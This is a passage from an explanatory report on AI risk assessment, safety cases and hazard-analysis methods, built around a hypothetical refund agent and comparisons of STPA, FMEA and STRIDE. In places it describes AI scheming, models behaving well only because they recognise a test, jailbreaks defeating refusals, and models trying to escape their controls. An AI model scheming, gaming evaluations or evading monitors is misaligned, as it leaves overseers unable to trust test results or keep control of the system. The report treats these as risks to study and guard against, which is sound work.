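Murray and colleagues could start from a well-known list of attack steps. Probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method, also requires analysts to identify possible failures beforehand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the method's first large application in 1975, using fault trees and event trees to analyse reactor accidents. Jackson and colleagues argue that the method fits language models poorly, partly because the models' errors can look like good answers.

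In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others proposed adapting the method. The assessor works through a list of the system's features rather than starting with a few familiar scenarios. The list has four headings: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's access and tools allow it to do) and impact domains (the areas of life it could affect). For the refund agent, the list might include writing persuasive messages, knowing the returns policy, having permission to pay €200, and affecting customers' money and privacy.

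For each feature, the assessor asks how competence and incompetence could each cause harm. An agent that misreads the returns policy refuses refunds the shop owes, while one that understands it very well might tell a customer which claims need no proof. The assessor then traces routes forwards from the features and backwards from the harms, and records the assumptions behind each route. The result is a report card that places each risk in a band instead of giving a single probability.

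A list of features may prompt ideas that a list of known attacks would not. Bands suit weak evidence but are harder to combine. If three steps each have a probability between 1 and 10 per cent, the chance of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, so the judgement is not independent.

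### Whether to put a number on loss of control

Carlucci and colleagues considered quantified modelling for their study of AI coding agents inside a developer, but rejected it. They accept that it can work for cybercrime, where ATT&CK supplies the steps and decades of records supply the numbers. One of the four researchers, Jakub Kryś, also worked on SaferAI's cyber models. But they say every stage of the method fails for loss of control, because there is no established way to divide the route to it into steps, no catastrophic case has ever happened, and tests of whether a model tends to misbehave are too immature to supply probabilities.

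The absence of catastrophes so far is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the true rate were 0.6 catastrophes a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in five years, so a clean five-year record cannot rule out a rate far above what anyone would accept. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant over those years, even though the models kept changing.

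The reason to use numbers anyway is that every sign-off already implies an estimate. Suppose the refund agent would save the shop €35,000 a year in wages. Managers who approve it on financial grounds are acting as if it will add less than €35,000 a year in fraud, whether or not they have done the sum. The best guesses give €30,000 of extra fraud, which supports approval, but the simulation's average of about €38,000 is more than the agent would save. Managers could not have seen this from a report that only called the fraud risk "moderate".

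The argument is partly right, but a sign-off implies only an upper limit on the expected harm, not an estimate of it. Managers who approve the agent may expect it to add €34,000 in fraud, or only €50. A system can also pass a fixed rule, such as "no single failure may cause a death", without anyone comparing costs and benefits.

Murray and colleagues give a better reason, which is that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. In their own report, for example, one route to the number of ransomware attempts starts from about 35 successful attacks per group per year and divides by an assumed success rate of 10 per cent, which gives 350. But their most likely values for the individual steps multiply to a success rate of about 6 per cent, which would give about 550 attempts, above the high figure of 500 in their table. A reader can find this discrepancy in a few minutes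 because the working is published, but couldn't have checked a rating of "high" in the same way.

Estimates are harder to check against events when the events are rare. If the shop expects four successful frauds a year and suffers twelve, it knows that the estimate was too low, because a true average of four would produce twelve or more only about once in a thousand years. A developer who puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 can't check that figure the same way, because ten years without one would be 99 per cent likely if the figure were right and 90 per cent likely if the true chance were ten times higher.

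So the critics are right to object to a single overall probability for loss of control. It would depend mostly on a guess about whether the model would try to escape its controls, and measuring everything else carefully would make that guess look more solid than it is. Their objection is weaker for individual safeguards. A developer could test these as the shop would test its approver, by planting harmful changes in its own code and counting how many get past both automated monitoring and human review. The planted changes must be as hard to spot as those a capable model would write, which is difficult to arrange. The developer can then report the chance that a harmful change gets through if the agent attempts one, and leave the chance of an attempt as an open assumption for whoever signs off the system.

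## Safety cases and the decision to release

An analysis can change a release only if its findings reach the person who makes the decision. Engineers in safety-critical industries keep a hazard log for this purpose. It lists each hazard, what the organisation has done about it and what work remains.

### From a hazard to a signature

The entry below is for one cause of the hazard H-1. The results, sums and names are invented.

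| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: The system has cleared a refund that the shop does not owe. |
| Cause | The approver sees only the agent's summary, so she approves a €400 claim for a parcel that arrived. |
| Requirements | R-1: Her screen must show the order, delivery and refund records. R-3: When the agent's summary wrongly supports a claim, she must accept no more than 10 per cent of such claims. |
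| Test | Mix 100 such claims with ordinary cases. She passes if she accepts four or fewer. |
| Result | With the records on her screen, she accepted three. |
| Residual risk | About €400 a year, or €4,200 if customers learn what misleads the agent. Nobody has estimated the losses from wrong delivery records. |
| Accepted by | Maria Keller, finance director, on 11 May, for the current model and the €200 limit |

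The residual risk estimate is based on an assumed 500 requests a year for large refunds the shop does not owe, averaging €400 each. The agent recommends paying 2 per cent of them, and the approver accepts at most 10 per cent of those recommendations. That gives at most 500 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1 wrongful payment a year. At the agent's 21 per cent error rate for misleading receipts, the shop would lose up to 500 × 0.21 × 0.10 × €400 = €4,200 a year.

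*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the person in the last row the risk owner. Keller can accept the risk or spend more to reduce it. Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", used in British safety regulation, she should keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. She could turn down a second approver at €30,000 a year, but she should pay €300 for an on-screen warning about the misleading receipts.

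The principle is less helpful for catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite, and they suggest that the principle eases this problem. It is hard to see how, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. The developer would also need to set a maximum probability of catastrophe above which no benefit could justify release.

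If the log left out the cause, somebody would probably write the requirement as "the approver must take care", which nobody can test. If it did not link R-1 to a hazard, a manager who wanted faster approvals might remove the delivery record from the screen as clutter. If it recorded the result only as "tested", the entry would look the same whether the approver had accepted three wrongful claims or thirty.

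If the residual risk were left out, Keller might think the test had dealt with H-1 completely, although the delivery records can still be wrong. People need her name to know whom to ask when the shop wants to raise the limit.

### The structure of a safety case

A single entry covers a single cause. To approve the whole system, Keller needs an argument that the safeguards are enough together, and a safety case provides one. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Part of the shop's safety case might look like this:

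- **Top claim:** The agent is acceptably safe to handle this shop's refunds, with a €200 limit and a human approver.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** Wrongful refunds will cost the shop less than €5,000 a year.
    - **Argument:** A large wrongful refund has to get past either the approver or the payment software, and each stops nearly all of them.
    - **Evidence:** The approver accepted three of 100 planted claims. The payment software blocked every test payment above €200.
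    - **Ground for doubt:** The approver may have recognised the planted claims.
  - **Sub-claim 2:** Customers receive the refunds that the shop owes by the deadline.
  - **Sub-claim 3:** The agent does not reveal one customer's data to another.

A safety case can easily omit the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for frontier AI for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The approver's score, for example, supports sub-claim 1 only if the planted claims resemble real ones, she works the same way on a busy day, and every large refund must go through her or the software.

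Safety engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. Shop accounts showing €9,000 of wrongful refunds last year would rebut sub-claim 1. Planted claims that all had the same date would undercut the evidence, even if the approver were just as careful with real claims.

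The method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires a team to refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt before relying on the top claim. One defeater can affect several parts of a case, so *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form that records where each doubt came from and which parts it affects. In the shop, unreliable delivery records would weaken both sub-claims 1 and 2, because they could lead staff to pay false claims and refuse honest ones.

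### Arguments for frontier models

For a frontier model, the top claim is usually about catastrophic harm. McDermid and colleagues describe standard arguments a developer can use to support that claim.

The first argument, inability, is that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. To support it, the developer needs tests in which skilled people try hard to get dangerous help from the model, including by training it further. The developer also needs evidence that the testers were good enough, because they might fail even if the model could give that help. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong this argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. The argument also no longer holds once a new model can cause the harm.

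A developer whose model could cause the harm may argue from control, claiming that safeguards prevent the harm. The evidence has to come from attacks on those safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, can succeed tens of per cent of the time in tests, while traditional safety targets can be one failure in a million operations or lower.

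Suppose jailbreaks defeat a model's refusals one time in five, and the developer wants at most one harmful answer per million attempts. The other safeguards can then miss at most 1 in 200,000 of the attempts that reach them. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, the safeguards would have to stop about 600,000 such attempts in a row. Nobody is likely to run that many realistic attempts, so the developer would also have to argue from the design, for example that the safeguards do not share a weakness.

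The third argument is that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. As an example, Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, who reported that a training method had reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The remaining scheming would count as residual risk. But a model may behave well because it has recognised a test, so a low rate of scheming in tests is weak evidence by itself. Researchers might get better evidence if they could examine the model's internal workings.

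McDermid and colleagues also describe deference, in which the developer relies on another AI system's judgement that the model is safe. They consider this highly questionable, partly because two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations.

The shop combines three of these arguments. The agent cannot reveal orders that it has no permission to open, which is an inability argument. The payment software enforces the €200 refund limit, which is a control argument. For refunds up to that amount, the shop has to trust the agent to follow the policy, which is probably the weakest part of its case.

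### When the list of hazards is incomplete

Hazard analysis lists the ways the top claim could be false. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes how to build a safety case from this analysis. The analyst divides the top claim into losses to prevent, then divides each loss into hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. For each scenario, the analyst gives evidence that a safeguard prevents it.

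Mylius found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He argues that a safety case built this way can give little assurance that the developer has found every significant risk.

If nobody in the shop has considered that a customer could split a false €750 claim into five messages, each asking for less than €200, the argument for sub-claim 1 covers only single refunds above €200. The customer would then get the €750 even though the approver and the payment software had both passed their tests, and even if Keller checked every line of the safety case and found no mistake.

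A systematic method makes such gaps less likely, and Mylius suggests that working through the steps can build confidence that a safety case has not missed any causes. But the finished case will look just as complete if the analyst has left the card company out of the control structure. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

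The shop can roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by asking two teams to search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, then its 15 scenarios are half of a total of about 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so they have missed about five. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, so they should have different backgrounds.

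### Nimrod and the problem of confirmation bias

A team that has to show a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

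In the official inquiry's report, *Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Parallel Project Training's reprint of the review's summary, describes how the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. They left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the hazard that led to the fire was among those they had not dealt with. The officer who signed off the case had not checked it carefully.

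The hazard was already on the list, so a longer list would not have saved the aircraft. Someone needed to refuse to sign off while so many entries were unfinished. AI developers could easily assume, in the same way, that a model is safe because their staff have used it for months without trouble.

Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see a risk of this in frontier AI, where developers tend to write the safety case after building the model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. OpenAI (2026) has since proposed safety cases for training.

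The Nimrod accident is evidence that a bad safety case can be worthless, but it does not show that good ones prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. The argument for using them in AI therefore rests more on long practice and plausible reasoning than on measured results.

### Looking for reasons not to release

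One reply to the criticism is to have someone else argue against the safety case. McDermid and colleagues describe a proposal in which the developer writes a safety case, a red team writes a "risk case" against it, and the regulator reads both. They think this may have considerable merit given the uncertainty about advanced AI.

Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This history is a reason to be cautious about the format, but it does not show that an independent challenge is useless. The red team needs access to the system and enough time, and its pay should not depend on the launch.

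Another reply is to ask how well the evidence would fit the opposite claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends this to counter confirmation bias. Suppose the shop runs a trial for a month and nobody complains about receiving a refund they were not owed. Hardly anyone would complain about that, so the lack of complaints is almost as likely if the agent pays hundreds of false claims as if it pays none.

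The test with planted claims is much more informative. An approver who accepts 2 per cent of wrongful claims in the long run would pass about 95 per cent of the time, while one who accepts 10 per cent would pass about 2.4 per cent of the time. The more careful approver is therefore about 40 times as likely to pass.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for doubts about a safety case suffers from confirmation bias and depends on each reviewer's expertise. A launch team could list twenty minor doubts, refute them all and leave out the one that would delay the release. Outsiders should be able to add doubts that the launch team cannot delete.

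### What makes sign-off a real decision

Keller's organisation should fix the criteria before anyone sees the results. If the approver had accepted seven planted claims instead of three in a test a week before launch, the launch team could have pointed out that 7 per cent is below the 10 per cent in R-3. But an approver who accepts 10 per cent in the long run would accept seven or fewer about one time in five. The shop set the pass mark at four for this reason.

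The shop also should not repeat the test until she passes. An approver with a 10 per cent acceptance rate who takes the test five times has about an 11 per cent chance of passing at least once. Ziosi and colleagues say the usual practice in risk management is to add safeguards when a risk is unacceptable and then assess it again. The shop would have to change something, such as the time she has for each case, and then run a new test with new claims.

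The signatory also needs the power to refuse, including the power to delay a launch and pay for more safeguards. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, a Ministry of Defence procedure, includes a step for when the safety case shows the system is not safe enough, so refusal is one of the expected outcomes. If Keller can only choose between signing today and signing next week, whoever set the launch date has already made the decision to release.

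The person who reviews a safety case should not be part of the launch team, and their bonus should not depend on the launch. According to McDermid and colleagues, the degree of independent scrutiny generally increases with the potential for harm. A finance director may be independent enough to review a system that handles refunds, but a model that could help someone kill thousands of people needs more independent scrutiny than a colleague can give.

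The drawback of independence is that outsiders know less about the system. Haddon-Cave criticised the routine outsourcing of safety cases and the lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft, and he wanted future cases to be "home-grown". A sensible division is for the people who know the system to write the case and for outsiders to challenge it. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of duty holders, the people responsible for accepting risk.

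Keller must also judge the risks together. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle under which an organisation can accept a higher risk in one place if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. The shop could reasonably accept more fraud on small refunds in return for less on large ones, since it bears both losses. It should not accept more leaks of customers' data in return for less fraud, because the customers would bear the harm while the shop kept the savings.

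Using a model internally also needs formal approval. Ziosi and colleagues say that outsiders know far less about how developers decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release it, and some researchers suspect that many developers have no proper process for deciding on internal use.

### When to repeat the analysis

Keller accepted the risk for a particular model and limit. Her acceptance should lapse if either changes, or if any other assumption in the case stops being true. The shop can agree before launch on what would trigger a lapse.

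| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model: the developer replaces the one behind the agent | The 2 per cent error rate, and the approver's ability to spot a wrong summary | Both measurements, with new cases |
| New tool: the agent can send replacement goods | The control structure, since the shop can now lose goods as well as money | The search for unsafe control actions |
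| New permission: the limit rises to €500 | The argument that the approver sees every refund above €200 | The fault tree and the estimate of losses |
| New users: the shop starts selling to businesses | The number and size of wrongful claims | The threat model and the residual risk |

Mylius points out that linking a safety case to the hazard analysis makes it much easier to see which parts of the case to revise after a change. If the limit rises to €500, the shop can follow the links from the limit to sub-claim 1 and leave the evidence on data leaks alone. Without those links, it would have to review the whole case or guess which parts the change affects.

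Some triggers are observations rather than planned changes. The shop might reopen the case if the approver accepts more than four of 100 planted claims in a later test, or if it loses €2,000 to wrongful refunds in any month. The second trigger depends on the log reviewer noticing the losses, so it will work poorly if the reviewer reads only a few of the logs.

The shop also depends on the model's developer to tell it when the first trigger in the table occurs. If the developer updates the model without notice, the shop may keep relying on a safety case for a model it no longer uses. It can ask for a fixed version or advance notice, and if neither is available, it can run a small set of planted claims every week.

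Changes too small to trigger a review can also add up. The shop might add a payment method in June, a new returns policy in August and two temporary approvers in November. If Keller's signature had an expiry date, perhaps a year after launch, someone would have to examine the combined effect. A system that changes every month should have an earlier expiry date.

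## What experiments show about which methods find more hazards

A safety case can only deal with hazards that somebody has found. If one method reliably found more hazards than the others, a developer could improve its safety case just by switching to it. Researchers have compared methods by having the same people use several of them, or by applying two methods to the same system, but most of the studies are small.

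### Three methods in a classroom

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft, using a different method for each. Between them, the groups used every method on every system. The design is fair because an unusually good group would help all three methods equally.

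Most of the students knew little about safety analysis. They had two hours of training in a method and then two hours to use it. Each group listed software safety requirements, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving.

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
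| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

These are averages over the three systems. The three methods differed significantly in effectiveness (p = 0.001 for STPA against fault trees and p = 0.021 for STPA against FMEA). STPA took significantly longer than either of the others. The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to use and understand did not differ significantly. They rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA (p = 0.003), although the paper's abstract reports no difference in applicability.

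The first column of figures adds up to 100 per cent, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner seem to have divided the number of requirements in each list by the total for all three. The shares therefore show only how long each list was relative to the others, not how many of the necessary requirements each method found. All three groups could have missed the most serious requirement without changing the shares. The researchers also did not measure how many of the listed requirements were wrong.

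The STPA lists were about 36 per cent longer than the FMEA lists but took 23 per cent more time to produce, so STPA's lead per minute was about 10 per cent. With only three reports for each method, that difference is too small to mean much. STPA's lead over fault trees was larger, at about 45 per cent per minute. However, the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more if they had been allowed to continue.

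The figures for requirement types probably favour STPA a little, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements partly by Leveson's own list of control flaws, which includes missing feedback. Analysts using STPA look for missing feedback as part of the method, so it is not surprising that they found some.

### Comparisons by STPA's developers

ARP 4761, an aerospace guide to safety assessment, works through the example of an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson and four colleagues repeated the example with STPA in 2014. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes their conclusion that STPA found hazards that the ARP 4761 process had left out, "particularly those associated with software, human factors and operations".

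Leveson developed STPA, and *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) describes the existing process as limited in its effectiveness for complex modern aircraft. Her team could also look for gaps in the older analysis, an advantage that whoever wrote the original example did not have.

In a reply on the mailing list, Ladkin (2014) said that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising too far from the result. That caution seems right, because an example in a manual is meant to teach the steps and may be less thorough than the analysis of a real aircraft. The example also has no service record, so nobody can check which of the extra hazards would have led to an accident.

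Sulaman and colleagues point out that most earlier comparisons came from people who had helped develop STPA. In one, STPA found every cause in the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft, as well as others. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, it produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses.

### Comparisons by other people

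Sulaman and colleagues made their own comparison of STPA and FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system. One of them had already analysed the system with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, used FMEA on the same documents and found 21.

After matching the two lists, the researchers had 30 distinct hazards. According to their table, 11 were on both lists, 11 came only from STPA and 8 came only from FMEA. (Their text gives 13 shared hazards and 9 from STPA alone, apparently because two broad STPA hazards each match two narrower ones from FMEA.) One hazard found only by STPA was the car braking automatically when it did not need to. The hazards unique to FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had one of the highest risk priority numbers in that analysis.

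The two methods also found similar types of hazard. FMEA found about as many software errors as STPA did, although STPA's developers had claimed that older methods cannot find them. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for lost or delayed signals. Neither method found a hazard from human error, perhaps because this system requires little from the driver.

The two-team estimate that the shop used for its own scenarios can also be applied to the number of hazards both analysts missed. The FMEA list covers half of the 22 STPA hazards. If it also covers half of all hazards, its 19 distinct hazards imply a total of 38, and both analysts missed about eight. This figure is rough because two methods designed to search different places will overlap less than two ordinary searches would.

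Because only one analyst used each method, the study also cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Suppose two analysts use the same method on a system with 38 hazards, and each has a 55 per cent chance of finding any given hazard. On average, each would find about 21, including 11 or 12 that both found and about nine that the other missed. Sulaman and colleagues found very similar numbers, so their result could have arisen without any difference between FMEA and STPA. The analyst who used FMEA also had about 20 years of experience in industry, while the one who used STPA had about five years in research.

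*Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis* (Song, 2012), a master's thesis, compares STPA with an FMEA that engineers had already done at the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada. The FMEA covered the computers that shut down the station's reactors in an emergency. Song applied STPA to one of their functions, which shuts down the reactor when its power gets too high. Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes with STPA than the engineers had found with FMEA, but judged the additional ones "not significant". They did not change the original report's conclusions, and the station's other safety analyses already covered them.

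Song still recommends STPA, mainly because its steps are clearer and it covers interactions between people and components. The thesis covers a single function, and Song did not have all the documents. But it is the only one of these comparisons in which somebody asked whether the extra findings would have changed anything, and the answer was no. It is hard to find anything new in a nuclear shutdown system that has already been analysed well, so STPA could easily add more to the first analysis of an AI agent.

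STPA looks better in studies by its developers than in studies by other people. This may be due to bias, or the developers may be better at using it. If they are better at using it, their results show what the method can do in expert hands, and a team using it for the first time should expect less.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complemented each other. They cite a 2007 experiment by Stålhane and Sindre that had a similar result. It compared FMEA with misuse cases, which describe how someone's use of a system could go wrong. Misuse cases were better for finding failures in how people interact with a system, and FMEA was better for finding failures inside it.

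### Safety and security together on a boat

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, analysed a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship that was meant to become autonomous. They used three methods that cover both accidents and attacks: FMVEA, which adds STRIDE's threats to FMEA; STPA with a security extension; and CHASSIS, which combines misuse cases with HAZOP's guide words.

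FMVEA mostly found problems with single components, such as a lost connection. STPA found more problems between components or people, such as an operator setting a route while the dock is busy with other ships. CHASSIS was good at finding steps performed in the wrong order. It took 82.5 hours in total. With STPA, drawing the control structure alone took 30 hours.

The comparison is uneven. The researchers applied FMVEA only to the boat's onboard computer, but used STPA to examine control of the boat's position, speed and course, and access to its systems. FMVEA's narrower scope likely explains why it found fewer problems elsewhere. The researchers also used the methods one after another, so they had already studied the boat twice before using CHASSIS. They did not publish a count of the hazards, and they left checking the results against the boat's actual incidents to future work.

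They did not name a best method, although they said that STPA interested them as a modern approach. They also found a gap in STPA's security extension. It looks for attacks that lead to unsafe control actions, so an analyst may miss badly encrypted data, which can leak without affecting how the boat moves. For autonomous systems that can learn, they considered none of the three methods sufficient and recommended continuous checks as the systems change.

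### The threats that STRIDE users miss

Studies of threat modelling have paid more attention to errors. An analyst can list a threat that is not real (a false positive) or overlook one that is (a false negative). Suppose experts have agreed on 40 threats to the refund system, and a team lists 20, of which 16 are among the 40. The list is 80 per cent correct but only 40 per cent complete. A reviewer can spot the four mistakes, but nothing in the list points to the 24 missing threats.

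Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured both kinds of error and the number of valid threats found per hour. The participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers, documented in about 50 pages. In the third year, the other 16 analysed a similar system that already had some security controls, to see whether the results still held.

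Scandariato and colleagues concluded that STRIDE is not hard to learn but takes a lot of time, and that teams using it miss many threats. The last finding matters most for a sign-off, because these teams followed the procedure, and a manager may assume that a team which has worked through all six kinds of threat has covered everything. The study had no group using a different method, so it cannot show whether another method would have missed fewer.

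There is little evidence for choosing between the several ways to apply STRIDE. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka et al., 2022) repeated an earlier experiment because previous results were inconclusive on some measures. The variants differ in whether analysts go through the elements of the system one at a time or the interactions between them. The replication set out to measure speed and correctness, neither of which shows how many threats the participants overlooked.

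Counting threats can also hide how serious they are. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one in which people consider risk at the start and one in which they consider it at the end. People who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats. Those who left it until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The two techniques did not differ in productivity. A developer deciding whether to release a system should normally prefer the technique that finds more high-priority threats, even if the other produces a longer list.

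### A field study in New York

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, studied threat modelling in a workplace rather than a classroom. They introduced it at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems and employed one of the researchers. The training took an hour, and they followed the results for 120 days.

TechBeacon, a technology news site, reports that 25 people took part and that most were still using the ideas a month later. In the first four months, the organisation blocked 541 more intrusion attempts, caught attempts to hijack five privileged accounts and found three vulnerabilities in its servers.

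The study involved real attacks on an organisation, so it is more relevant to sign-off than a count of items on a list. But it had no untrained group for comparison, and the number of blocked attempts depends partly on how often attackers try. Some blocked attempts might also have failed anyway. According to TechBeacon, the staff had previously been very busy responding to current threats, so some of the benefit may have come from setting aside time to think. The study is decent evidence that threat modelling is better than none, but it can't show which method to use.

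### Testing a language model as an analyst

A language model can produce a long list of hazards in minutes, and Carlucci and colleagues have used one to suggest scenarios. Murray and colleagues compared Claude with human experts on a different task, estimating numbers for scenarios that people had already written.

To test whether a model can find hazards, researchers have to count the ones it shares with experts, the ones it invents and the ones it omits. In a hypothetical example, experts list 30 scenarios for the refund agent, and a model lists 80. Of these, 24 match the experts' list. The experts examine the other 56, accept 16 as real and reject 40. So half of the model's list is wrong, and it omits six of the experts' scenarios. But the 16 new ones bring the number of real scenarios to 46, of which the experts found 65 per cent and the model 87 per cent. Researchers who treated the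 experts' list as complete would have marked those 16 as errors.

Train doors and aircraft brakes are poor tests of a language model's ability to find hazards, because its training data may include published analyses of them. A system that nobody has written about, such as a company's own refund process, would be a better test.

The order of work also affects what people find. If the shop's analysts read the model's list first, they may check it carefully and still not notice what is missing, so they should write their own list before they look at the model's.

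### Why analysts disagree, and what would settle it

Two people who use the same method on the same documents will often get different results. Sulaman and colleagues cite earlier work that considers this highly likely. Carlucci and colleagues expect people to draw different control structures, as does Song. Torkildson and colleagues expect FMVEA and STPA to give more consistent results than CHASSIS, which depends more on expert judgement, but they did not have a second team repeat the work.

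This disagreement makes methods hard to compare, because a study needs many teams to tell a better method from a better team. Sulaman and colleagues suggest a smaller step, in which two or more teams of three or four analysts each try out one method. They also suggest having experienced analysts draw up a full list of hazards to judge the results against. The teams should include working engineers. Students can show how hard a method is to learn, but they have no memory of past failures to draw on. Experienced engineers might find the same hazards with any method, or might benefit more from one that prompts them to consider something unfamiliar.

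Even a full list drawn up by experts contains only what experts think could go wrong. Waiting to see which hazards come true is also an unreliable test, because finding a hazard can lead to a fix that prevents it. Suppose the shop finds that customers can split a claim into five messages, and so applies its limit to the whole order. The loss never happens, and a researcher who looked only at the shop's incidents would count that hazard as a false alarm, even though it was the most useful finding in the analysis.

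Researchers could avoid this by testing the methods on systems that have already failed. They would give teams the original design documents, hide what happened later, and count how many of the actual causes each team found. They would also need to include similar systems that have run for years without trouble, because otherwise a method that flagged everything would look perfect. People who know about the failure could not take part, and a language model might have been trained on accounts of it.

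## What analyses of working systems and AI deployments have found

Google's engineers first used STPA on their own software in 2020 and have since described some of their findings. Researchers have also applied it to AI agents, though mostly from outside the companies that run them.

### The quota outage of 2021

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) describes two feedback failures behind Google's 2021 quota outage. A wrong usage figure led a program to plan a harmful cut, and nobody received a message about the cut during the weeks when they could have stopped it.

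Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* appears to describe the same outage. The wait was 30 days, and indicators showed that the cut was coming, but no engineer was watching them.

A correct usage figure would have prevented the outage, and a message to the engineers who ran the service probably would have too. A test of the program's calculation would have found no error, because the program gave the right answer for the figure it received. Google's engineers had worked hard on that calculation, but they understood less about how the usage figure reached the program. Several data collectors supplied results, which were then combined using some complicated arithmetic. Most of the improvements the engineers later identified were in parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to quotas.

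An analyst using STPA would ask why the program might cut a quota below what a service needs, and one obvious possibility is a wrong usage figure. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that this scenario stood out quickly when they analysed the program, but they do not say whether they did the analysis before the outage or after it, when they would already have known what to look for.

### Google's pilot and a flaw in Google Maps

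In a pilot that Google described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to Mylius, they found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot came close to testing a method on systems that had already failed. But the engineers worked for Google and may have known about the incidents, and the pilot did not compare the method with a different one given the same staff and time.

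Falzone and Treynor Sloss later made a larger claim, that Google's engineers had found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks. They say the scenarios varied widely in impact but do not say how many were serious.

Klein and colleagues give a more detailed example from Google Maps. An outside supplier sends Google lists of closed roads. Google's software compares each list with the previous one and sends only the changes to Maps. Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list. The software sends Maps an instruction to mark the street as closed, but the instruction gets lost. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the software detects no change and sends nothing, and Maps keeps showing the closed street as open.

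Klein and colleagues say that no component failed, which is a little generous, since an instruction has to go missing first. But a system this large has to cope with the occasional lost instruction, and this design couldn't detect one because the software never checked that Maps matched the last list. The analysis led Google's engineers to fix the flaw before it had caused an incident. They changed the design so that the software also receives the closures that Maps is actually showing.

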